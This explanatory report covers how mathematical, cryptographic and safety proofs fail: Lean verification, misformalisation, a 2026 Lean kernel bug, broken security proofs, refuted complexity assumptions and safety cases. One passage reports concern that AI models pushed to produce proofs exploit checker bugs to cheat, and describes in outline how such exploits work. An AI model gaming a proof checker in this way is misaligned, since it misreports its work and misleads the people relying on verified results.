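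The proof itself gives less cause for worry. An author can write `sorry` in place of a missing argument and the file will still compile, but with a warning. Otherwise, the author or an AI model can use any method that produces steps the kernel accepts. A proof's size can make it hard to check in practice. Buzzard ran out of memory while trying to compile Anthropic's proof, and declined to make any claims about it until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

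After the kernel has checked a proof, a user can ask Lean to list the axioms it relies on. For ordinary mathematics, the list contains at most three. Roughly, these are that two statements that imply each other are equal, that equivalent objects become equal when grouped by that equivalence, and that one can choose an element from any collection that is not empty. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates ordinary set theory into a close relative of Lean's logic and back again, with some extra assumptions about very large sets. Trusting Lean's axioms therefore requires little extra trust from someone who already accepts set theory. But anyone can declare a new axiom, and a contradictory one makes every statement provable. The list includes any added axiom that the proof relies on, as well as any leftover `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof.

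Lean can also let a proof rely on the result of running a compiled program, in which case the user has to trust the compiler and the functions it uses as well as the kernel. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) exploits this in a few lines, using a bug in a function that extracts pieces of text. The function gave wrong results at astronomically large positions. The kernel had no bug, but Lean still displayed its usual blue check marks beside the theorem. Users can identify such a proof from its list of axioms, which includes the assumption that compiled code is correct. Lean's manual says that the check marks are enough for everyday use, but it recommends stricter checks for code that might be malicious, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs.

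### Errors exposed in accepted work

Someone formalising a proof has to make every step work, including plausible ones that a referee might pass over. This is how mathematicians formalising the theory of divided powers in Lean discovered the error in Norbert Roby's lemma that Buzzard described in 2024. Divided powers let algebraists use expressions like xⁿ/n! in settings where they cannot divide by n!. Crystalline cohomology, a tool that number theorists had used for decades, depends on this theory. Specialists soon found another argument for the result that crystalline cohomology needed.

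In 2026 Joseph Tooby-Smith reported that a theorem in a 2006 physics paper is false. The theorem is about when a model with two Higgs fields is stable. Tooby-Smith found the error by trying to formalise the paper in Lean.

Authors can also use formalisation to test their own papers. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes an AI formalisation tool that its developers ran on their own work. The tool proved all twelve results in a paper on optimal transport as printed. For a paper on neural causal models, it proved 20 of 29 results and refuted two that could not be repaired. Neither of those two was a main result, which fits the pattern in the classification of finite simple groups, where supporting claims failed but the final theorem held.

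### How often experts get the statement wrong

The best evidence on misformalisation comes from *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, a study of one of the leading journals. Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026) read the 207 papers that the journal published from 2020 to mid-2026, excluding retractions and corrections. They rated how hard each paper's main theorem would be to state in Lean, from 1 (Mathlib already had all the definitions) to 5 (supplying the missing ones would be a major research project). Over ten months they wrote formal statements of 50 main theorems by hand, starting with the easiest while trying to cover many subjects. They did not formalise the proofs, but published the statements as a challenge for others.

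| Difficulty of stating the theorem | Papers | Formal statements written | Formal proofs by 2 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 40 | 36 | 28 |
| 2 | 37 | 11 | 11 |
| 3 | 56 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (hardest) | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 207 | 50 | 40 |

The team reviewed every statement in depth and then had AI models audit each one three times, twice with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and once with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. The audits found nothing of mathematical significance for 32 papers. For 7, they found that the paper had left out an assumption without which its theorem was false, and for the other 11, they found mistakes by the formalisers.

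The missing assumptions were mostly trivial. A theorem by Manjul Bhargava about random polynomials needs their degree to be at least 3, because it is false for degree 2. One by Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Terence Tao needs a certain set to be non-empty. People had caught slips in two more papers before the audits, including a definition that had "least" instead of "greatest". That makes 9 papers out of 50 (18%) whose printed statements needed some correction, although most of them probably would not have misled any specialist.

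The 11 mistakes by the formalisers are more worrying, because they were experienced Lean users working on statements that were mostly easy to write, and they had passed all 11 in their own review. If the 50 were a random sample, the 95% interval around that 22% would be roughly 12% to 36%. The rate for harder statements may well be higher. However, the team corrected all the mistakes before release, and nobody had found another by early October.

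Such a rate is also a reason for caution about the 4% of papers in Google DeepMind's collection that have a refuted key result, because misformalisation alone could account for all of them. If 22% of the papers had a misformalised key result, and a fifth of those mistakes turned a true statement into a false one, 4.4% of papers would have a refuted key result for that reason alone. Both the 22% and the fifth are guesses for DeepMind's collection.

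By 2 October, less than seven weeks after the statements went up on a public leaderboard, participants had submitted accepted formal proofs for 40 of the 50. Axiom Math's system had proved all 40, and the next best had proved 34. So at least 80% of these main theorems are true, once the small corrections have been made and provided that the formal statements are faithful. The other ten were unproved but could still be true, so the share of false theorems is between zero and 20%. This is encouraging evidence that the main theorems in a top journal are true, at least those that are easy to state. It is weaker evidence that the published proofs were correct, because a submitted proof need not follow the paper.

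Browning and colleagues were surprised by how much authors leave to convention. Authors may not state that their sets are measurable, meaning that the sets can be assigned a size. They may refer to a "solution" of a differential equation without saying which definition they mean, although some definitions accept functions that others reject. A formaliser has to choose an interpretation, and sometimes only the author knows which one is right. Browning and colleagues wrote to authors in such cases.

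Formal Conjectures, a public collection from Google DeepMind that consists mainly of open problems, has needed many more corrections. According to Browning and colleagues, it held 3,604 formal statements on 2 October, and its maintainers had by then accepted 511 fixes for misformalisation. That is about one fix for every seven statements, but the error rate may be different because one fix can cover several statements, one statement can need several fixes, and some mistakes remain undiscovered. The formal statement of an open problem is especially hard to check because nobody has a proof to compare it with. If an AI model proves a famous conjecture in two lines, the formal statement is most likely wrong.

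### The kernel bug of summer 2026

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with help from AI. The conjecture says that if you take any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the invalid disproof.

*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026), by Lean's creator, de Moura, explains the bug. Lean lets users define new types of object, including types built out of other types. For one complicated kind of definition, the kernel rewrote the definition in a simpler form and checked only that form. Some parts of the original were missing from the simpler form, so the kernel never checked them. Someone could hide a meaningless expression there and use it to prove a contradiction. Since everything follows from a contradiction, the bug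 made it possible to "prove" any statement.

Ordinary Lean code could not trigger the bug, because the part of Lean that reads what users write would have rejected the expression first. An attacker needed a program that sent definitions directly to the kernel. Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on 28 July. Within an hour, Lean's developers had a fix that makes the kernel check the part it had skipped, and they then released corrected versions.

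The false disproof had also passed nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in another programming language. Nanoda did not have the same bug, but Kumar's file exploited a different one. Nanoda's developers had already fixed it, so only a week-old version accepted the file. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, the computer scientist Paulson (2026) used the case to question the value of such checkers, and knew of no instance where one had detected an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura offered some counterevidence that nanoda had caught all of the further mistakes an OpenAI system had found in Lean's kernel. But those test cases came from a deliberate search, so they don't answer Paulson's point about errors that arise in normal use.

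De Moura's post-mortem does not name any real theorem that lost its proof because of the bug, but it also does not say that none did. A proof could have relied on the bug only if a person or an AI model had bypassed Lean's normal input in an unusual way, which is unlikely in mathematicians' everyday work.

AI-written proofs are a more serious concern, since a model pushed to produce a proof might exploit a bug if that is easier than finding a valid one. Boldt warns in *Explanations, Prompts, and Formalizations* (2026) that models have found bugs that let them cheat. But Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) never having seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to, and describes the apparent exceptions as publicity stunts. Breitner is well placed to hear of such cases, though a successful exploit might go unnoticed.

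More bugs turned up as people used AI to search for them. The September release notes for Lean (2026) list three more faults in the kernel, all fixed, that could have let it accept invalid proofs. Breitner responded by building con-leche, a checker written in Lean that comes with its own proof. AI models wrote most of the checker under his supervision. De Moura explains in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that the proof establishes that whatever con-leche accepts can be interpreted consistently in set theory. This rules out the kind of programming mistake Kumar exploited.

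The proof does not rule out every error. It assumes that set theory is consistent, it was checked by the official kernel, and the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could have bugs. Breitner therefore also had AI translate con-leche into the programming language Rust and prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. A false proof would now have to pass several checkers with different weaknesses. When Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

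### Reading "checked in Lean"

The phrase "checked in Lean" can mean several things. In November 2026 Buzzard proposed four questions to ask about any Lean code, particularly if AI wrote it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* also lists them, and in short they are:

1. Does the formal statement match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
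4. Does it exploit a bug in the official kernel?

Only the first question requires mathematical judgement. For the third, Lean's developers provide a tool called comparator. The user supplies a file with a trusted version of the statement. According to Lean's manual, comparator then compiles the proof in isolation, replays it with the kernel and confirms that it proves exactly that statement. This prevents a large body of code from changing what a word means without the user noticing. Running several up-to-date checkers deals with most of the fourth question. None of this helps if the trusted statement is wrong.

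As a collection, the 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 are far from passing all four tests. Retraction Watch reports that they concern 372 problems. Buzzard estimates that only about 45% of the papers came with any Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary from the middle of the paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, and Buzzard expects that most of the code would pass the tests, but as of November nobody had applied them systematically.

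Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) found in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof, though no one had confirmed that the formal statements matched the originals. Fourteen papers had needed repairs, in addition to the three that OpenAI withdrew because of a sign error.

None of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code, but this is very weak evidence that Lean prevents errors. All three failed because of a single error, and about 55% of all the papers had no Lean code, so an error in one paper chosen at random would more likely than not have been in an unchecked paper. A better reason to think Lean would have caught the mistake is that its kernel would have rejected the step with the wrong sign.

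### A checked theorem with an unchecked proof

Even if all four answers are satisfactory, the written proof in the paper can still be wrong. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) distinguishes two tasks that people confuse. In one, an AI model receives a correct formal statement and a written proof, and succeeds if it produces any Lean proof that compiles without gaps or extra axioms. In the other, it has to translate the whole text faithfully, including every definition and step. Success at the first task shows that the theorem is true but not that the written argument works, because the model may have repaired a mistake or proved the theorem another way.

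In Proposition 6 of the *Elements*, for example, Euclid argues that if two angles of a triangle are equal, the sides opposite them are equal. He supposes that one side is longer, cuts it to the length of the other, and derives a contradiction. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) describes a Lean proof that instead compares the triangle with its mirror image. The kernel accepts this proof, and would still accept it if Euclid's own argument contained a mistake.

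In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. The proof shows that a smooth flow can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid, and it came with a Lean formalisation. Bastounis and colleagues argue that the Lean proof does not match the written one. According to Reed (2026), in a news report for El-Balad, the mismatch is in Lemma 8.6, where m + 4 became m + 5.

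This mismatch does not cast doubt on the theorem, because the Lean proof establishes the formal statement regardless of what is in the paper. Similarly, the Unbalanced Group Theorem stayed true when Walter's argument failed. The mismatch matters to someone who wants to learn from the written proof or reuse one of its lemmas, because they need to know whether Lean has checked that lemma as stated in the paper.

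Bastounis and colleagues also prove, more generally, that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is harder than any computational problem, including the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop. No algorithm can solve the halting problem for every program or translate every mathematical text faithfully. But this result concerns all possible texts, and a careful reader can often tell that a particular translation is right, just as programmers often prove that a particular program stops. The theorem does rule out an automatic test of faithfulness that always works, so a clean report from an AI auditor can never be a guarantee like the kernel's.

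A formal statement can match the official wording of a problem and still miss what people wanted to know. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that OpenAI's result seems to qualify for a million-dollar prize, but only through a controversial loophole. Changing the Lean code could not settle that dispute, because it is about what the people who set the problem meant to ask.

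### Which errors remain

If a complete proof passes several current checkers without unusual axioms, errors inside the proof have almost no chance of surviving. These errors include wrong signs, forgotten cases and false lemmas borrowed from other papers, since a borrowed lemma must be either proved or listed as an assumption. A missing condition is also hard to overlook, because the proof fails without it. Most of the errors that went unnoticed for decades in published proofs were of these kinds.

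Most of the remaining risk is that the formal statement is wrong, and that risk depends on how much someone has to read to understand the statement. One of OpenAI's results is that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a certain region. Leech and colleagues note that its formal statement takes nine lines and uses Mathlib's own definition of the function, which leaves little room for a mistake. By contrast, Xena Project reports that the statement of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and that Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. A proposed formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines that are not in Mathlib.

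Buzzard thinks the best evidence that the classification is stated correctly is that Axiom's code proves it. The proof is good evidence against some mistakes. If a definition described the wrong group, the real one would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. But if a definition were too loose and let extra groups onto the list, the theorem would only become easier to prove. Proving known facts about each defined group, such as its size, would be a better test for that kind of mistake.

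Boldt concludes that mathematicians who report results from AI should have to supply a formal proof, because such a proof is much more likely to be correct than a long, unfamiliar informal argument. That seems right for pure mathematics, where the statement is usually short and many people understand it. Engineers who prove that a program is safe have a harder task, because their formal statement also has to describe hardware, users and attackers.

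## How often have proofs that a system is secure or safe failed?

Nobody knows how often proofs of security or safety fail, because nobody has checked a random sample of them. The evidence consists of examples, including two standardised encryption methods whose security proofs were wrong, though it took 14 and 17 years for anyone to publish an attack on ordinary use. Proofs of this kind are the closest precedents for a proof that an AI system is safe, because attackers and accidents test the conclusion whether or not anyone rereads the proof. Some of the failed proofs contained a mistake, while others were valid but left out part of the real system or relied on a false assumption.

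### How a security proof works

A security proof shows that breaking a system, under a stated model of attack, is at least as hard as solving a problem assumed to be hard. It does not show that the system is unbreakable. The proof gives a procedure, called a reduction, that would turn any successful attacker into a solver of the hard problem, so if nobody can solve the problem, no such attacker exists.

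An encryption scheme that Michael Rabin published in 1979 has a short reduction. Let N be the product of two large secret primes. To read a message, an attacker has to find a square root modulo N, meaning a number whose square leaves a given remainder when divided by N. Suppose someone has a program that does this. Anyone can then use the program to find the secret primes:

1. Pick a random number r, and give the program the remainder of r² after division by N.
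2. That remainder normally has four square roots, which are r, N − r and another pair. The program cannot tell which one was the starting point, so half the time it returns a root s from the other pair.
3. In that case (s − r)(s + r) is a multiple of N, but neither bracket is. So s − r is divisible by exactly one of the two primes, and a quick calculation of its greatest common divisor with N reveals which.

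With N = 77 and r = 10, dividing r² = 100 by 77 leaves a remainder of 23. If the program returns 45, then s − r is 35, and the greatest common divisor of 35 and 77 is 7, a prime factor of N. If it returns 10 or 67, one tries again with a new r. Breaking the scheme is therefore about as hard as finding the prime factors of N.

The proof covers attackers who only read messages. Its reduction also shows that the scheme is unsafe against attackers who can ask for decryptions. If the owner's device returns a square root of any number a stranger sends it, the stranger can use the device as the program in the reduction and factor N.

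A reduction can also lose strength. Suppose it turns an attack that takes t steps into a solver that takes 2⁴⁰ × t steps, and that the hard problem takes 2¹²⁸ steps to solve. The proof then rules out only attacks that take fewer than 2⁸⁸ steps, and anyone who assumes the system withstands all attacks of fewer than 2¹²⁸ steps is relying on something that nobody has proved.

### Proofs with a mistake in them

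In 1994 Mihir Bellare and Phillip Rogaway published OAEP, a way of preparing messages before encrypting them with a method such as RSA. MasterCard and Visa included it in a payment standard. Its proof was meant to cover attackers who can have other messages decrypted, even after seeing the encrypted message they want to read. In 2001 Victor Shoup pointed out that the proof covered only requests made before the attacker saw that message. He also gave evidence that no proof of the usual kind could close this gap for every encryption method OAEP was supposed to work with. Later that year Eiichiro Fujisaki and three colleagues proved OAEP secure when used with RSA, its main use, although their proof gives a weaker guarantee than the original claimed.

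The encryption method OCB2 was broken despite having a security proof. It encrypts a message so that the recipient can also detect any tampering. Rogaway published it with the proof in 2004, as a faster version of an earlier method, and it became part of an international standard in 2009. In 2018 Akiko Inoue and Kazuhiko Minematsu found an error in the proof. *Cryptanalysis of OCB2* (Inoue, Iwata and colleagues, 2019) describes practical attacks on both the secrecy of messages and the detection of tampering.

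Minematsu explains in slides where the proof failed. Rogaway treated OCB2 as an outer procedure built on a smaller component. He proved that the component is secure, and that the outer procedure would be secure with an ideal component. To combine the two results, he argued that an attacker could not tell the real component from the ideal one. But the component is secure only under certain restrictions on its use, which OCB2 sometimes violates. The proof relied on what Philip Davis called splicing, where an author cites a theorem and leaves the reader to confirm that its conditions hold. The changes that made OCB2 faster than its predecessor also introduced the flaw. A later version, OCB3, has a smaller weakness when users choose short values for a number that must never repeat. This weakness also comes from a condition that the proof left implicit.

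Two security proofs for XCB, a method of encrypting disks, were wrong. David McGrew and Scott Fluhrer published the first in a refereed paper in 2007. It was meant to show that anyone who could break XCB could also break AES, the standard cipher inside it, with similar effort. XCB became a standard in 2010. As Bernstein recounts, researchers looking for mistakes in the proof later found one, along with a fast attack for disk blocks of unusual length, and their refereed paper offered a new security theorem for normal lengths. In autumn 2024 two teams independently published fast attacks for normal lengths as well. One of them identified a fatal flaw in both proofs, and McGrew and Fluhrer agreed.

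Bernstein's list of proof errors includes several more from cryptography. The table dates each proof from its publication.

| Proof | Published | Error exposed | Years | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAEP | 1994 | 2001 | 7 | Others proved the result for RSA |
| Kurosawa and Ogata | 1999 | 2008 | 9 | Bernstein found an error |
| Galbraith, Malone-Lee and Smart | 2002 | 2015 | 13 | Bernstein found an error |
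| Dent | 2003 | 2005 | 2 | Dent withdrew several theorems |
| OCB2 | 2004 | 2018 | 14 | Practical attacks |
| XCB | 2007 | 2024 | 17 | Fast attacks |
| Hofheinz, Hövelmanns and Kiltz | 2017 | 2018 | 1 | Counterexamples, then an erratum in 2021 |

The median is 9 years, close to the 11 years for the long-lived errors in pure mathematics. Both figures cover only errors that somebody has found.

In cryptography, even a counterexample can be conditional. The ones in the last entry, by Bernstein and Edoardo Persichetti, work only if an encryption scheme with certain properties exists, which is plausible but unproven.

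Mistakes can also make a secure system look weak. A preprint posted in October 2021 presented a quantum algorithm for finding the shortest vector in a lattice, a problem that matters for encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Bernstein questioned one of its steps within two weeks, and it was withdrawn in September 2022 because of an error in the analysis. Another quantum attack on lattices, posted in 2024, was found to be wrong within nine days. Neither paper had passed peer review, so these cases don't count as failures of accepted proofs.

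### Are wrong security proofs rare?

Cryptographers have argued about how reliable security proofs are since 2004, when Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes posted *Another Look at "Provable Security"*. OAEP's proof was short, clearly written and famous, yet essentially no one examined it for seven years. Koblitz and Menezes asked whether anyone carefully reads the longer, worse-written proofs of less famous results. They argued that mathematics has a tradition of examining all important papers closely, and that theoretical cryptography lacks it. Their 2019 survey collects many more flawed proofs, along with correct theorems that people had treated as proving more than they do.

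Oded Goldreich, a leading theorist of cryptography, defended the field in 2007, calling the flawed proofs "unfortunate (and rare) cases". He argued that they show the need to verify proofs carefully, because proofs are the only way to tell facts from conjectures. Jonathan Katz and Yehuda Lindell go further in their standard textbook, calling security proofs an "iron-clad guarantee" relative to the definition and assumptions. Bernstein objects that this can apply only to correct proofs, and that readers do not know which proofs are correct.

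Neither side has counted how often these proofs fail. Bernstein notes that Goldreich gave no figures to support the word "rare", and that a reader is more likely to hear about a proof than about the later discovery of its error. Koblitz and Menezes do not say how many sound proofs there are to compare with their examples. Their favourable view of mathematics rests on two famous cases, Fermat's Last Theorem and a fast test for prime numbers, and the long-lived errors in leading mathematics journals count against it. Both sides could be right, since known errors will be rare if hardly anyone looks for them.

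Goldreich's advice would still make sense if wrong proofs were common. To judge whether security proofs are worth having, one would need to compare how often attackers break systems with a proof and similar systems without one, and nobody seems to have measured that either. A written proof also gives critics something definite to check. In OCB2's case, the conditions that the proof placed on the component led critics to the attacks.

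Bernstein also uses OCB2 and XCB to argue that every false claim should count as an error, because a theorem that specialists consider easy to fix can still lead to disaster for people who use the unfixed version.

### Correct proofs that leave something out

In 2017 most Wi-Fi networks used a security protocol called WPA2. When a device joined a network, it exchanged four messages with the access point to agree on a fresh encryption key. Changhua He and colleagues had proved in 2005 that this exchange keeps the key secret and confirms each side's identity. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could make a device reinstall a key it was already using. This reset a counter whose values must never repeat under the same key, which made the encryption much weaker.

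Vanhoef and Piessens's attack did not contradict the theorem, because the attacker never learned the key. The proof covered how the two sides agree on a key, but its model left out when and how often a device installs the key. Rereading the proof for invalid steps would not have revealed the problem. Manufacturers fixed the flaw with software updates.

Programs verified with proof assistants or similar tools can fail for the same reason. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca, Kaiyuan Zhang and colleagues examined three research systems in which several machines have to stay consistent with one another. By reading and testing the code, they found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results.

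None of the bugs was in the protocols that the developers had proved correct. Most were in the unverified code that connects the verified part to the network, the files and the operating system. For example, a proof might assume that a file always contains what the program last wrote. If a crash leaves the file half written, the proof no longer guarantees what the program will do when it restarts. The rest of the bugs were in the verification tools and in the specifications, where an error is the same problem as misformalisation in mathematics.

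This is fairly good evidence that verification works on the part of a system it covers, since mistakes in such protocols are common and hard to find by testing. Fonseca and colleagues studied only three systems and did not choose them at random, so the 16 bugs do not give a failure rate for verified software. They do show that the first place to look for bugs is the boundary between what the developers proved and what they assumed.

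### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Even when a reduction is correct and its model is complete, it guarantees nothing if the problem it relies on turns out to be easier than people assumed. The most striking recent example comes from the theory of algorithms, where researchers also use reductions to argue that problems are hard.

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of them. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), that for some constant c greater than 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps. A stronger version, SETH, concerns k-SAT, where each condition can involve up to k variables. It implies that as k grows, the exponent in the number of steps the best algorithm needs approaches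 n, the exponent for trying every combination.

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had refuted both. Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that for any fixed k, the new algorithm solves k-SAT in a number of steps that is, apart from smaller factors, at most

2^(C × n × log log n / √(log n))

for some constant C. The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for every positive c. It shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, the fraction is 1 when n is 2¹⁶, 0.75 when n is 2⁶⁴ and 0.5 when n is 2²⁵⁶. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) contains a separate refutation, whose core algorithm an internal Claude model had found on 16 October with no human input. Both results have proofs in Lean.

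The refutation makes no difference to anyone who needs to solve 3-SAT on a real computer. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. But hundreds, perhaps thousands, of published theorems have the form "if ETH is true, this problem has no fast algorithm". These theorems are still correct, but because ETH is false, they no longer give any reason to believe that the problems have no fast algorithms.

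Fortnow points out that the conclusions are not automatically false too, but some are. One example concerns colouring the n points of a network with three colours so that linked points always differ. Two true-or-false variables can record each point's colour. One condition per point rules out the unused fourth combination, and three conditions per link, each involving four variables, rule out matching colours. The result is a 4-SAT problem with 2n variables, which the new algorithm solves in fewer than 2ᶜⁿ steps for any positive c once n is large enough, although ETH implied that this was impossible.

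Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, show how to save slightly weaker versions of many such results. They rely on a more cautious assumption, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990. For 3-SAT, SH amounts to assuming that no algorithm finishes in about 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1, such as 0.99. The new algorithm does not contradict SH, and Brunner and colleagues proved that the usual reductions still work under it, with a small loss in the exponent. In the table, o(n) stands for anything that grows more slowly than every fixed multiple of n, and ε for any positive number, however small.

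| Problem | Running time that ETH ruled out | Running time that SH rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Colouring a network of n points with three colours | 2^o(n) | 2^(n^(1 − ε)) |
| Finding a round trip through all n points of a network drawn without crossings | 2^o(√n) | 2^(n^(1/2 − ε)) |
| Placing guards to watch a terrain with n corners | 2^o(n^(1/3)) | 2^(n^(1/3 − ε)) |

Researchers who had always used the weaker assumption would have lost nothing in October 2026. But SH is also unproved, and Brunner and colleagues already discuss which weaker hypotheses could replace it if it fails.

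### Other assumptions that fell

In the same month that ETH was refuted, *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) presented an algorithm found by Claude that refutes several more assumptions. Researchers had long believed that 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, takes about n² steps. The new algorithm takes about n^1.9992. Another of the refuted assumptions concerned finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network.

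The same algorithm affects a security proof. Rio LaVigne, Andrea Lincoln and Virginia Vassilevska Williams had designed a way for two people to agree on a secret key in public that forces an eavesdropper to do much more work than they do. Its security rests on the difficulty of the Zero-k-Clique problem, which is to find k points in a network of n points such that the numbers on the links between them add up to zero. The obvious method takes about nᵏ steps. *New Techniques for Proving Fine-Grained Average-Case Hardness* (2020) calls the assumptions behind such schemes "plausible". These assumptions concern randomly generated networks, but Alman and Vassilevska Williams's algorithm works on every network, so no version that requires essentially nᵏ steps can be true.

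The practical loss is tiny. For k = 3, the number of steps falls from about n³ to about n^2.9983. With a million points, that is about 2% fewer steps, and the real algorithm would be slower than the obvious one because of the enormous constants these formulas leave out. An assumption can therefore be false as stated without helping an attacker in practice. Someone who wants to keep the scheme has to restate the assumption with a smaller exponent and work out how much security is left.

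Finding a safer replacement is difficult. *The Planted Orthogonal Vectors Problem* (2025) suggested basing such cryptography on a different problem, which asks for lists of zeros and ones that never have a one in the same position. That problem lacks the additive structure of 3SUM and Zero-k-Clique, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams's method does not speed it up. But SETH was an important reason for thinking it hard, and SETH has turned out to be false. Alman and Vassilevska Williams were also unable to speed up the versions of 3SUM with four or more numbers. By 17 November, Chan, Itakura and colleagues (2026), in *3SUM Made Simpler (Without Matrix Multiplication)*, had sped up every version with an odd number of numbers.

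These assumptions had survived decades of attempts to refute them. In Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch published notes from about two years earlier on why he believed three of them, mainly because many people had tried to find faster algorithms and failed. All three are now false, while a fourth favourite, the Unique Games Conjecture, has been proved. We can't treat one out of four as the success rate for hardness assumptions, because Gasarch chose the list himself and wrote about it because of the refutations. But the refutations do weaken his main reason, because failed attempts are evidence that a problem is hard for the people who tried, and AI models have now found algorithms that those people missed.

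One could avoid the risk by proving, without any assumptions, that a problem is hard. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) argues that the refutations make such proofs more important, but also says that they are far beyond current techniques for computers in general. For now, most security proofs will still rely on assumptions that could turn out to be false.

### Safety cases

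Engineers usually cannot reduce the safety of an aircraft or a nuclear plant to one mathematical problem. Instead, they write a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The evidence may include test results, calculations, accident records and expert judgement. A safety case can fail in all the ways that a security proof can, and it may also contain weak reasoning that mathematicians would not accept in a proof.

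In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), William Greenwell, John Knight and colleagues classified the fallacies they found in a small set of real safety arguments. Their classification includes circular reasoning, unsupported assertions, ambiguous language and the omission of important evidence. The study shows that professionals make these mistakes in important documents, but it does not give the share of safety cases that contain a fallacy. A system can also be safe even if the argument for its safety is flawed, just as a theorem can be true even if its proof is wrong.

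The Nimrod, a British reconnaissance aircraft, had a flawed safety case and was also unsafe. In September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The Ministry of Defence and its contractors had completed the fleet's safety case the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the safety case had missed the danger of fuel leaking near a hot pipe, and that a competent one would have prevented the accident. The people who prepared it had treated the work as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown successfully for about thirty years was "safe anyway".

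A good record is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem. Suppose a fleet has flown 300,000 hours without a fire. If the true rate were one fire per 100,000 hours, the chance of seeing no fires would be 5%, so the record gives reasonable confidence that the rate is lower than that. But if the requirement is one fire per ten million hours, a fleet with twenty times that rate would still have a 55% chance of flying those 300,000 hours without a fire.

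Some researchers have tried to make safety cases more rigorous by giving each piece of evidence a number and calculating how much confidence the whole argument deserves. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway (2017) reviewed these proposals in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. The proposers usually supported a method with an example where it gave a sensible answer, and seldom tested it in an experiment or on past cases. Graydon and Holloway showed that the methods can give implausible answers, and concluded that nobody should use them to help decide whether to put a critical system into service until there is better evidence that they work.

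A simple formula for combining confidence levels can mislead. Suppose engineers writing a safety case are 99% confident that they have dealt with nine of ten hazards, and give the tenth zero because they never examined it. Their average confidence is 89%, even though the tenth hazard could destroy the system. Multiplying the numbers gives zero, which avoids that mistake, but the product can be too low in other cases. With a hundred hazards at 99% each, the product is 37%, which is correct if the doubts are independent. If the doubts all come from a single shared assumption that is 99% likely to be true, the engineers can be 99% confident that they have dealt with every hazard. The individual numbers are the same in both cases, so no formula that uses only those numbers can give the right answer to both.

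## Which well-known philosophical arguments turned out to be flawed?

Philosophers seldom all agree that an argument has failed, so this section covers only arguments whose author publicly gave them up or whose own assumptions were shown to yield a contradiction or a counterexample. Seven famous arguments qualify. In six of them, a critic identified a step that does not hold, although one of the six still has defenders. Frank Jackson abandoned the seventh, about consciousness, though no one had refuted it. An eighth case, Robert Aumann's theorem on disagreement, made news in 2026 as a broken proof, but the theorem is true.

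### Frege's Basic Law V

Gottlob Frege wanted to show that arithmetic is part of logic. The first volume of his *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik* appeared in 1893. It relies on extensions, where the extension of a concept is the collection of things that fall under it. The extension of "planet", for example, is the collection of all planets. In outline, Frege argued:

1. Every concept has an extension, and two concepts have the same extension exactly when the same things fall under both. Frege called this Basic Law V and treated it as a law of logic.
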